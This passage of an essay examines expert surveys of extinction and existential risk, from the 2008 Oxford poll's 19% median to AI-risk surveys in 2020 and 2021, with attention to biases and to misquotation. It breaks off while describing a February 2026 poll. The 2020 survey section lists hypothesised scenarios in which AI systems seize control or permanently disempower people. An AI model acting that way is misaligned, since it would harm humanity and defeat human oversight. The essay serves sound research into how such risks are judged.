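To compare the total with estimates for other periods, people often convert it into a yearly risk. If the risk is a constant $r$ per year, the chance of surviving for 92 years is $(1-r)^{92}$. A 19% risk of extinction leaves an 81% chance of survival, so:

$$r = 1-0.81^{1/92} \approx 0.23\%$$

That is about 1 in 440 per year, and Aird lists the same 0.23% in his database. Dividing 19% by 92 gives 0.21%, which is slightly too low because it ignores that humanity can die out in a given year only if it has survived until then. Converting the median gives the same result as converting every answer and then taking the median, because the conversion keeps the answers in the same order.

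The result is about 200 times the 1 in 87,000 per year mentioned earlier for natural causes, so respondents must have thought almost all the danger came from people. It is also more than twice the 0.1% per year in the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change. Over a century, 0.1% per year comes to 9.5%, which *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* lists beside the survey's 19%. The comparison is poor because Stern did not mean the 0.1% as an estimate, which is why Aird left it out of his database. The forum post itself calls it an upper-bound modelling assumption.

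A constant yearly risk is also a strong assumption. If it continued indefinitely, humanity would have only about a 10% chance of surviving another thousand years, but the form did not cover those later centuries. Sandberg expected the danger to grow even before 2100, though he thought there might still be time to prepare safeguards against nanotechnology, AI and biotechnology.

If the yearly risk had instead started at zero in 2008 and risen steadily, with the total up to 2100 still 19%, it would reach about 0.46% per year by 2100, twice the constant rate. The chance of extinction between 2008 and 2026 would have been 0.8%, compared with about 4% under a constant risk. Given that humanity has survived to 2026, the chance of extinction before 2100 would be 18.3% with a rising risk and 15.6% with a constant one.

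## The authors' caveats and what happened to them when the 19% was quoted

Sandberg and Bostrom put their warnings in three sentences directly below the table of medians. They say the results should be taken "with a grain of salt". They left out non-responses, although some people who left a space blank may have meant a probability of zero rather than no opinion. They add that many cognitive biases probably affected the answers, including unpacking bias and the availability heuristic, along with "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism".

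The authors did not estimate how large any of these effects were, or judge whether the 19% was more likely to be too high or too low. They did not forbid anyone to quote it, and the cover page shows how to cite the report, above a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily the institute's.

### Blank answers

A blank on this form could mean either "I don't know" or "0%". An astronomer might skip the nanotechnology questions because he has no idea, and leaving him out of the median is then reasonable. But someone who thinks nuclear terrorists could not kill everyone might also leave that space blank instead of writing 0%. Leaving that person out removes one of the lowest answers, which pushes the median up.

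The effect can be large. Suppose 30 people return the form and 20 of them answer a particular question, with four people each giving 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The median of those 20 answers is 5%. If the ten blanks all meant zero, the median of all 30 answers lies between the 15th and 16th lowest. The ten zeros come first, so these are the fifth and sixth lowest written answers, which are both 1%. Counting the blanks as zeros moves the median to about the 25th percentile of the written answers, which in this case cuts it from 5% to 1%.

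More generally, if $n$ people answer and $b$ others mean zero by a blank, the corrected median lies at about this fraction of the way up the written answers:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{b}{n}\right)$$

With five such blanks beside 20 answers, the fraction is 37.5%. Once the blanks outnumber the answers, the median is zero whatever anyone wrote.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many blanks they found, but readers could work out a minimum by counting the dots in their plots. If one plot had 40 dots and another had 28, at least 12 people must have skipped the second question. A reader could then add 12 answers of zero to see how far the median fell.

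The blanks probably affect the medians for some individual hazards more than they affect the 19%. Someone might reasonably think nuclear terrorism cannot cause extinction, but hardly anyone who attends a conference on global catastrophes would leave the overall risk blank to mean that extinction before 2100 is impossible. Counting blanks as zeros might therefore lower several hazard medians and leave the total roughly unchanged. The small gap between the sum of the hazards and the total would then grow, although nobody's opinion about unlisted hazards had changed.

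### Unpacking bias

Unpacking bias is the tendency to give an event a higher probability once someone lists its possible causes separately. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If $H$ is the description that someone is judging, $A$ is the alternative and $s$ is support, the judged probability is:

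$$P(H,A)=\frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(A)}$$

Spelling out what $H$ includes tends to raise $s(H)$, and with it the judged probability. Spelling out what $A$ includes tends to lower it.

In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States had a natural cause. Others judged the natural causes separately, giving 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for all other natural causes. These three categories cover every natural death, so their sum should have been 58% too, but it was 73%.

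Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take a question as a hint, for example by assuming that a researcher who mentions cancer must think it important. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The percentages still added up to more than 100%, even though a telephone digit gives no hint of what the researcher thinks.

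Experts make the same mistake within their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" totalled 69% on the long one. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

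In a second experiment, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man admitted with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes:

- dying in hospital (14% on average);
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26%);
- living for between one and ten years (55%);
- living for more than ten years (69%).

Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the averages add up to 164%. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about and too little to the alternatives, which the question did not list.

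The order of the questions on the 2008 form may have raised the estimates of overall risk. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted their results table by extinction risk, but their appendix lists the hazards in a different order, starting with nuclear terrorism and ending with all wars, and then gives the total. Since that order does not match the ranking in any column of the results, it may well be the order on the form. If so, respondents had already considered eight ways for humanity to die out when they reached the question about overall risk, and support theory predicts that they gave a higher total than they would have without the list.

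As an invented example, suppose a respondent's support for extinction is 1 and their support for survival is 9, which gives a 10% risk. If reading the eight hazards doubles the support for extinction, the estimate becomes 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%. A list of reasons why humanity might survive could have the opposite effect. If it doubled the support for survival too, the estimate would return to 10%. Nothing in the 2008 report suggests that the form included such a list.

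Respondents had to remember hazards that were not on the form, such as asteroids and climate change. The Stanford doctors gave too little probability to diseases missing from their list, and the respondents may have done the same with unlisted hazards. A form with 16 hazards might therefore have produced a total above 19%.

Unpacking bias should also have raised the estimates for each hazard. In experiments on this bias, the estimates for the parts usually add up to more than the estimate for the whole, but the 2008 hazard medians add up to slightly less than the median total. This is weak evidence against the bias, because the respondents, unlike the Tel Aviv doctors, could see all eight hazards at once and adjust their answers to fit, and because medians need not add up.

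Asking about the risk of extinction instead of the chance of survival probably made less difference. Redelmeier and colleagues tested a similar change of wording on 149 medical students, using the same heart attack patient. Half judged the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. The researchers concluded that people overestimate whatever a question spells out, whether or not it is the thing they have to judge. But in a 1999 study by Macchi and colleagues, one group judged how likely alcohol was to freeze at a lower temperature than petrol, another group judged the reverse, and the averages added up to less than 100%. If that happens because people know little about freezing points, it could happen with extinction too.

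Lists can affect decisions as well as probability estimates. When Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and a headache to another group of students, 20% recommended a brain scan if the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did if it also mentioned four more serious conditions. The 2008 respondents gave advice to policymakers on the same form as their estimates, and much of it concerned nuclear weapons, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, all of which were on the list.

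The word "bias" can mislead here, because the experiments mostly show only that people are inconsistent, not that the higher answer is wrong. The long list may have reminded the Stanford doctors of diseases they had overlooked, and Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break broad categories down. In Tel Aviv the higher answers do seem to have been worse, because every group overestimated the frequencies in the medical literature. No such frequencies exist for human extinction, so although the list of hazards probably raised the total, it is much harder to say whether it made the total less accurate.

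### Availability, optimism and pessimism

People use the availability heuristic when they judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember or imagine an example. This often works because common events are easy to remember, but it fails when an event is memorable for some other reason. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that their subjects overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The subjects also exaggerated deaths from some specific causes, partly because they heard about these disproportionately often or found them easy to remember. According to the forum post *[SEQ RERUN] Availability*, students in the research thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed 20 times as many.

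Nobody can remember a case of human extinction, so the 2008 respondents had to rely on what they could imagine. A detailed story about one hazard, perhaps from a lecture the day before, would make that hazard seem more likely. Respondents would tend to assign too little probability to disasters that nobody has thought of yet, because they had no story about them to draw on. The lack of precedent can also make extinction itself feel impossible, much as Manheim's disease experts at first refused to believe in a natural disease that kills a billion people. Availability could have raised the estimates for some hazards and lowered others, so its overall effect on the 19% is unclear.

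Optimism and pessimism differ from availability because they affect all of a person's answers in the same direction. A pessimist might double every estimate, and an optimist might halve them. The median hardly changes if the group has as many optimists as pessimists, but if most respondents lean the same way, it moves with them, and polling more people of the same temperament does not correct the shift. Sandberg and Bostrom do not suggest which way their respondents leaned.

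### How the organisers quoted the figure

Bostrom, one of the poll's authors, cited it four years later in his paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). He wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue. In a footnote, he gave the 19% as the median from "one informal poll among mainly academic experts" and warned that these respondents were not necessarily representative of the wider expert community.

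The footnote adds that warning and the description of the respondents as mainly academic, neither of which was in the 2008 report, but it omits the caveats about blanks and biases. The paper also uses the figure to support a sentence about existential risk, which includes permanent disasters with survivors, although the poll asked about extinction. Anyone who gave 19% for extinction should have given at least that much for existential catastrophe, which would put them near or above the top of the 10–20% range.

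The footnote also cites the Stern Review's assumption of 0.1% per year, which it converts to 9.5% over a century. The 9.5% and the 19% are close to the ends of Bostrom's range, although he does not say he derived the range from them.

In the main text, he adds that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. He also doubts that any rigorous statistical or scientific method can assign precise probabilities to the more speculative scenarios, where he thinks much of the risk may lie. His case for prevention does not depend on the 19%, because he argues the stakes are high enough for even a small probability to matter.

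Bostrom's general advice is to include the chance of error in the estimate itself. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of some disaster at one in a million but has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

The same calculation gives "a grain of salt" a more exact meaning. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the poll is worthless. If they would have put the risk at 1% without the poll, they should end up at 10%, and if they would have said 40%, they should end up at 29.5%. A reader who distrusts the poll therefore still needs other grounds for putting the risk near zero.

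The Future of Humanity Institute also included the survey in an online reading list, which dates from 2013 or later. Its one-line summary gives 19% as the median probability of extinction by 2100, with no caveat beyond calling the survey an informal expert poll. Other entries on the list are just as short, but the institute did correct a common misquotation of the astronomer Martin Rees, whose "fifty-fifty" chance was about the survival of present civilisation, not extinction.

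### How other people quoted it

Journalists dropped more of the caveats. Vice reported that experts surveyed in 2008 had given humanity a 19% chance of dying out this century. It left out the words "informal" and "median", so the figure could seem to come from a careful study in which the experts agreed on a number. Vice also used the figure to argue that the Stern Review's 9.5% was low compared with what others had estimated.

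In July 2018, Liv Boeree wrote in Vox of a "5 to 19 percent chance" of complete human extinction by the end of the century, and referred to the Oxford survey. The survey's median answer was 19%, so about half of those who answered the question gave at least that much. Putting 19% at the top of a range makes it look like the pessimistic end of the uncertainty.

The source of the 5% is unclear. It could be the 2008 median for AI or for nanotech weapons, in which case the range runs from the risk of a single cause to the risk of all causes combined. It could also be the Global Challenges Foundation's 2016 annual report, which put the risk of extinction at 0.05% or more per year, or about 5% per century.

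The person who posted *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* on the Effective Altruism Forum had been telling people that the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 10%, or 5–19%, and wanted better evidence for that figure. The post acknowledges that the evidence is weak and calls the 2008 survey "casual" and "informal". In conversation, though, the poster seems to have given only the number and a remark that it would be nice to get it below 1%.

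The post's phrase "taken together" wrongly suggests that the 19% is the sum of eight estimates, rather than the answer to a ninth question. This also obscures the unpacking problem, because a reader who believes the 19% is a sum has no reason to ask whether reading the list influenced that answer.

The poster listed four sources for the 5–19% range: the Oxford survey, the Stern Review, the Vox article and a 2016 report from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project. By the poster's account, the Vox article drew on the Oxford survey, and the 2016 report cited the survey and the Stern Review and added that a reasonable estimate was hard to make. Apart from the unexplained 5%, the four sources rely on one informal poll and one modelling assumption, so anyone who counted them as four independent estimates would be far too confident.

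Wikipedia's editors quoted the 19% more carefully. In October 2021, the article *Global catastrophic risk* attributed it to an informal survey of experts at a conference. The article quoted the phrase "with a grain of salt" and gave the survey's limitations as the reason, but didn't name any of them. It also included a much lower estimate of 3% for the same outcome and deadline, from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Readers probably learn more about how uncertain the 19% is from that comparison than from the quoted phrase.

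The table compares the passages that give the 19% as a single figure.

| Source | Informal? | Median? | Other warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Respondents not necessarily representative |
| Future of Humanity Institute's reading list | Yes | Yes | None |
| Vice | No | No | None |
| *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* | Yes | No | The estimates are weak |
| Wikipedia | Yes | No | "With a grain of salt" |

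None of these passages mentions the blanks, unpacking bias or availability. Aird's database doesn't explain them either, but its notes identify the figure as a median and direct readers to the plots of individual answers. The omission matters most for the blanks and unpacking bias, because both probably raised the answers. A reader who knows only that the poll was informal has no reason to think the figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

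### Figures for single hazards

Wikipedia's editors also copied the survey's extinction figures for individual hazards into a table and shortened the labels. The "single biggest engineered pandemic" became "Engineered pandemic", and the total killed "in all nuclear wars" became "Nuclear war". The new labels no longer showed that some figures covered a single event and others a total. The table also listed the overall probability first, although Sandberg and Bostrom had listed it last.

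Later sections of the article, on AI and biotechnology, gave the 5% for superintelligence and the 2% for engineered pandemics without any caveat. Both attributed the estimate to a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, but neither mentioned that the survey was informal or that the number was a median. A reader who went straight to one of these sections would have missed the "grain of salt" warning and might have taken the number for the institute's own view.

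In the AI section, the 5% came directly after another 5%, from a 2016 survey of AI experts. The two surveys asked different questions, so the matching figures don't confirm each other. The 2016 figure is the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if human-level AI arrives, while the 2008 figure is the chance that superintelligent AI both arrives and kills everyone before 2100. Someone who thought human-level AI had only a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 could give 5% in the 2016 survey but, to be consistent, would have to give no more than about 2.5% in the 2008 one.

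## Later polls of researchers on a single hazard: nuclear war and AI

After 2008, several researchers polled their colleagues about one hazard at a time. This gave the organisers more room to define their terms, and respondents did not have to think about eight kinds of disaster at once. But nobody repeated the 2008 question. The later percentages refer to different things, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2008 median estimates of extinction risk, which were 1% for nuclear war and 5% for AI.

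### Denkenberger's 2018 questionnaire on nuclear war

David Denkenberger is an engineer who works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. In 2018 he wanted to compare spending charitable money on AI safety research with spending it on preparations to produce food if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. For this he needed to know how much of humanity's long-term future a nuclear war would destroy. He sent a questionnaire to 31 researchers who study global catastrophic risk and got seven replies, including his own.

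Respondents estimated the percentage by which a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential if ALLFED did not exist. Their mean answer was 17%, compared with 5% for a lesser disaster that cut world food production by a tenth.

The 17% is an expected loss, not a probability of extinction, and it assumes that the war has already happened. Someone could answer 17% because they see a 17% chance that civilisation collapses for good and an 83% chance that it recovers completely, or because they expect it to recover in every case but to end up 17% worse than it could have been. Denkenberger thought a nuclear war very unlikely to cause extinction directly. He was more worried that survivors might never rebuild, that the trauma might lead to a global dictatorship, or that people might later build the bad values of a damaged society into powerful AI.

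To get a yearly figure, his model multiplies this loss by the chance of a war in any given year:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = P(\text{war in a year}) \times \text{share of the future lost}$$

The expected loss was about 0.29% of humanity's future potential per year. If a nuclear war would reduce that potential by 17%, this implies a yearly chance of war of about 1.7%. Denkenberger based that chance on an earlier analysis of inadvertent war, in which one side launches its missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack. A critic pointed out that the highest estimate in that analysis, 7% per year, would mean a nuclear war roughly every 14 years. At that rate, the chance of going 72 years without one would be about 0.5%. Denkenberger agreed that the long period without nuclear war ruled out the highest values, but he thought the general size of the estimate was right.

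Anders Sandberg, who had run the 2008 poll with Bostrom, made his own version of the model and got about 0.051% per year, less than a fifth of Denkenberger's figure. He started from the 72 years without nuclear war. If every yearly probability is equally plausible beforehand, that record gives a 1 in 74 chance, or about 1.4%, of nuclear war in the next year. He then lowered this to 0.7%. His final figure of 0.051% therefore implies that a nuclear war would destroy about 7% of the future on average.

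The two versions differ by a factor of 2.4 on the chance of war and by about the same factor on the damage. Only the damage estimate came from the poll, so half of the disagreement has nothing to do with what the seven respondents thought.

The published version of the model, in Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, gives ranges as well. The survey-based version puts the loss from a full-scale nuclear war between 1% and 90%, and Sandberg's version puts it between 5% and 10%. In each case there is a 5% chance of a value below the range and a 5% chance of one above it. For the type of distribution they used, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends:

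| Loss of future potential | Survey-based range | Median | Sandberg's range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 1% to 90% | 9.5% | 5% to 10% | 7.1% |
| 10% fall in food production | 0.03% to 40% | 1.1% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.01% |

The medians for nuclear war are quite close, but the survey-based version has a much higher mean because it allows for a small chance that almost everything is lost. For the smaller food disaster, the medians differ by a factor of about 100. Sandberg evidently thought the world would recover from a bad harvest, while the survey-based version allows for the harvest starting a chain of worse events, such as a war.

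With only seven replies, a single answer of 90% would contribute 13 of the mean's 17 percentage points. Denkenberger noted that his own estimates tended to be close to the survey's medians, so the means made preparing food look more worthwhile than he thought it was. He repeated this in a later online comment.

Respondents might also have been unusually favourable to the project. At least three quarters of those invited did not reply, and people who think a project is pointless may not bother to fill in its questionnaire. On average, respondents estimated that ALLFED's work had already reduced the damage from nuclear war by 4% and from the smaller disaster by 5%. They thought another $100 million of preparation would reduce it by a further 17% and 25%. One reader asked how an organisation that had mostly produced papers and workshops could have achieved so much, and Denkenberger replied that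 the means were probably a little high.

Denkenberger and his co-authors also polled participants at an Effective Altruism conference, whose attendees try to do the most good with their money and careers. The poll was about losing electricity and industry, so it does not provide a second estimate for nuclear war. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) used it for disasters such as extreme solar storms and coordinated cyberattacks. Nuclear weapons are relevant only because a bomb exploded at high altitude can disable the electricity grid across part of a continent. The paper deliberately leaves out disasters that also block the sun, which were the main subject of the 2018 questionnaire.

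### The 2011 conference questionnaire on AI

In January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute held another conference in Oxford, on the nature and future of intelligence. The institute described the participants as experts and students from a wide range of backgrounds. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports 35 returned forms, a response rate of about 41%, which implies that roughly 85 people could have answered.

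This report is much more informative than the 2008 report. It reproduces the form and gives the respondents' fields: eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in other academic subjects and business. Most had thought about the subject before, with an average of 3.75 on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "major research focus".

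The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. One question was about the ultimate consequences of creating a machine at or beyond this level. Respondents divided their probability among five boxes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe".

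Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the answers, but their text gives no average for any of the boxes. They write that respondents put more weight on the two extremes than on the middle. Many individuals gave a high probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one, so the pattern did not come from averaging optimists with pessimists.

Even an exact average for the worst box would not be comparable with the 5% for AI in 2008, because the 2011 question assumed that somebody builds the machine, set no deadline, and included catastrophes that people survive. The label is also ambiguous, since an outcome can be extremely bad without being an existential catastrophe. The report's discussion of results shortens the label to "extremely bad", so anyone who skips the form at the end will miss that the box mentioned existential catastrophe.

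Most of the form was about other things, especially timing. *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), the blog post that announced the results, begins its summary with the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, which was 2050. The median was 2028 for a 10% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Respondents who gave later dates for the 10% chance also tended to assign a higher probability to a neutral outcome.

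For the last question, respondents estimated the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in an upcoming match. The median was 64.5%, with answers from 30% to 90%, and Watson won. A forecast of 64.5% gets a Brier score of about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. One quiz is a very small test, and predicting its result is a different skill from predicting what happens decades after someone builds a superintelligence. Still, the question was easy to add, and the 2008 poll had no comparable one.

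Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", a slightly stronger caution than they had given in 2008. They said the respondents were self-selected and that some had come in visiting groups whose members presumably had similar views.

### The 2020 survey on AI risk scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose whom to survey more carefully. In August 2020 they invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. Most of those invited worked at one of a dozen organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, the funder Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The rest were independent researchers.

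Respondents estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, using Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. A catastrophe was "due to AI" if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

These figures are not in the summary that the three organisers published in June 2021, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. One of them gave the numbers in an online discussion of a different survey. The published summary is about another question: if AI does cause an existential catastrophe, how will it happen? Respondents gave probabilities for five scenarios and for "other scenarios":

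- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world;
- several AI systems learn to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all control;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some control;
- developments in AI make a war between humans far worse;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

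Each of the five scenarios had a median between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had 20%. The five medians are similar because people disagreed about which scenario to worry about and their disagreements roughly balanced, not because researchers found the five about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less.

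The first three scenarios, which all involve AI systems with the wrong goals, are also a real example of medians that do not add up. Their medians sum to between 30% and 37.5%, but when the organisers added up each respondent's own answers for the three, the median total was 50%.

Respondents had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about a fair die).

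The definition of "due to AI" also caused problems. In the comments below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader described a nuclear war in 2050 that an advanced, well-behaved AI would have prevented had it existed. Under the definition, that war counts as a catastrophe due to AI, even though no such AI existed. One of the organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. He guessed that most respondents had not thought of them.

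*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, a post from October 2021, explains that when a question uses a vague concept, respondents can answer different questions without anyone noticing, and the organisers then average the answers as though they were about the same thing. More exact wording would not always have helped, because researchers had not yet agreed on how to divide up the subject. The post suggests adding open questions or interviewing people instead. With so few researchers to ask, interviews might not take longer.

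The organisers also told respondents not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This excluded uninformed guesses, but *Lessons learned* warns that people who have spent a long time on a scenario are more likely to take it seriously. Anyone who dismissed a scenario after ten minutes would have left it blank, so the instruction may have raised the estimates.

### Bensinger's 2021 survey

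Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, began his survey after an argument on an online forum. He had criticised an analysis for giving a low probability to some kinds of AI risk, and he wanted to know what researchers in the field thought. In May 2021 his questionnaire went to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, including some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people, or about 38%, answered. The number invited is approximate because he relied on contacts at most of the organisations to pass the survey on, and one of them gave him a figure from memory.

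There were only two main questions, which *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* sets out. Both asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

1. humanity does not do enough technical research on AI safety (median 20%, mean about 30%);
2. AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

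Neither question had a deadline, unlike the question in the 2026 poll. For the first, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that makes an enormous effort on safety. His example was a world where ten thousand top researchers have the equivalent of 200 years to work on the problem before anyone builds human-level AI.

Some respondents gave very different answers to the two questions. One put the first at 20% and the second at 90%, because technical research seemed necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 15% and 50%, partly because human preferences might be so inconsistent that no AI could ever satisfy them in a way people would have endorsed beforehand. Others gave almost the same answer to both questions. One answered 1.9% and 2%, and another 98% and 96%.

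Bensinger published his methods about six days before the results so that readers could make predictions. One reader expected a median of 10% and a mean of 18% on the first question, well below the actual 20% and 30%. Bensinger himself had claimed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put a risk much like the one in his first question above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who said they worked at one of the five and did safety or strategy research, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10%. He thought opinion had probably shifted since he first made the claim in 2017, but he also took the result as a sign that he had been overconfident.

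He warned readers against drawing strong conclusions, because people's views may have affected whether they replied. Many respondents also described their probabilities as uncertain or unstable, which a median does not show.

### Why the two AI surveys disagree

The two surveys went to similar people within nine months of each other, but their results differ widely. The closest comparison is with Bensinger's second question.

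| | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Bensinger, second question |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2020 | May 2021 |
| Answers | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | Future worth drastically less than it could have been |
| Cause | Any avoidable failure in handling AI, including misuse | AI systems not doing what their users wanted |
| How people answered | Chose from a list of percentages | Wrote any number |
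| Known MIRI staff | 1 of the 43 who named an employer | 5 of the 27 who named an employer |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted misuse of AI and wars made worse by AI, as well as systems that do not do what people want. If both groups of respondents had the same views and understood the outcomes in the same way, the median answer in 2020 should have been at least as high as Bensinger's, but it was a third of his.

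In the online discussion of Bensinger's results, Aird, who compiled the database of risk estimates, expressed surprise that they were higher than most earlier estimates. Another commenter suggested, as Bensinger had, that researchers might play down their estimates in public to avoid seeming strange. Aird objected that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2008 poll and the one by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, had given lower numbers. Anonymity alone therefore cannot explain Bensinger's higher estimates.

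People in the discussion offered several other explanations, and the published figures help with some of them.

**Chance.** With groups this small, a few unusual people can move the average. The largest possible effect is easy to calculate. For a given mean, answers are most spread out when everybody says either 0% or 100%. If that had happened in both surveys, and the respondents were random draws from the same large population, the typical chance difference between the two means (the standard error) would be:

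$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times 0.60}{44}+\frac{0.23\times 0.77}{75}}\approx 0.088$$

The actual difference is 17 percentage points, nearly twice that, and the real answers were less extreme, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, neither group was a random sample.

The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a median of 70% and a mean of 80% on the second question. They made up 19% of the people who named an employer, compared with 2% in the 2020 survey. Excluding them lowers Bensinger's mean from 40% to about 35%, but some MIRI staff may remain in the sample because 17 respondents did not name an employer. MIRI staff made up 17 of the roughly 117 people invited, so up to 12 of the respondents who named no employer could also have worked there. Excluding everyone who named no employer as well gives a mean of 28% and a median of 26%.

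The mean is then only five points above the 23% in the 2020 survey, but the median is still more than twice the 2020 median. MIRI's share of the answers may therefore explain much of the difference between the means, but much less of the difference between the medians. Even the explanation for the means is uncertain, because the people without a named employer may have been more pessimistic for some other reason.

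Bensinger invited people from OpenAI and DeepMind, which the 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did not. No respondents said they worked at DeepMind, and those from OpenAI had a mean of about 21%, which lowered his average. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited several smaller groups whose main subject was not advanced AI. They also looked for people who had taken the time to form their own view of the risk, whereas Bensinger wanted anyone who did research on long-term AI topics. It is hard to say whether that difference would raise or lower the answers.

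One of the 2020 organisers suspected that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even though the two were supposed to mean much the same. Some respondents may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition.

Comments from Bensinger's respondents show that some answers depended heavily on how the respondent read the question. One answered 50% to the second question but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. Another's answer would have dropped from 56% to 38%, and a third's from 96% to 85%. A fourth was unsure whether to count a wonderful future that could have been far better, and tried to give an answer between the two readings.

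Participants in the discussion also disagreed about how much value must be lost for the loss to count as drastic. Bensinger said he would count losing 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while others thought the term meant losing most of it. The questionnaire had not specified a threshold, and Bensinger later said he would probably include one if he ran the survey again.

The 2020 respondents chose from a list of percentages that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this could make low answers look more normal. The organisers used a list because people reason badly about very small probabilities when they have to write their own.

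Bensinger pointed out that people who had followed the forum argument knew he considered the risk high. They might have adjusted their answers towards his view, or wanted to please him. His job at MIRI may also have mattered.

The available figures cannot separate these last three explanations. Everyone who saw the words "drastically less" also wrote their own number and received the survey from Bensinger, while everyone who saw "existential catastrophe" chose from the list and received it from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. To measure the effect of the wording, somebody would have to give each version to a random half of the same group and keep everything else the same.

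## The February 2026 poll at the Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026 a new group of researchers answered a question about the total risk from all causes, as the Oxford participants had in 2008. They were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only event that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) organises for people who work on reducing existential risk.

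Very little about the 2026 Summit is public, and one reader who searched for its name found only the report on the poll. CEA published more about an earlier Summit. Its *Summit on Existential Security 2023* announced a residential event for about 160 people, a tenth the size of the organisers' main conferences. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests for their work and for how helpful they might be to other attendees. The organisers also asked roughly 25 people to recommend lesser-known contacts.

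### The questionnaire and the report

The organisers polled attendees before the 2026 event and published results for the 59 who agreed to publication. They do not state how many people received the questionnaire, how many answered but declined publication, or where the respondents worked. If the Summit was as large as in 2023, which is only a guess, the 59 would be about 37% of attendees.

The question on risk was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Each respondent gave one number covering both outcomes and all causes. Respondents also answered questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and which problems deserved more resources.

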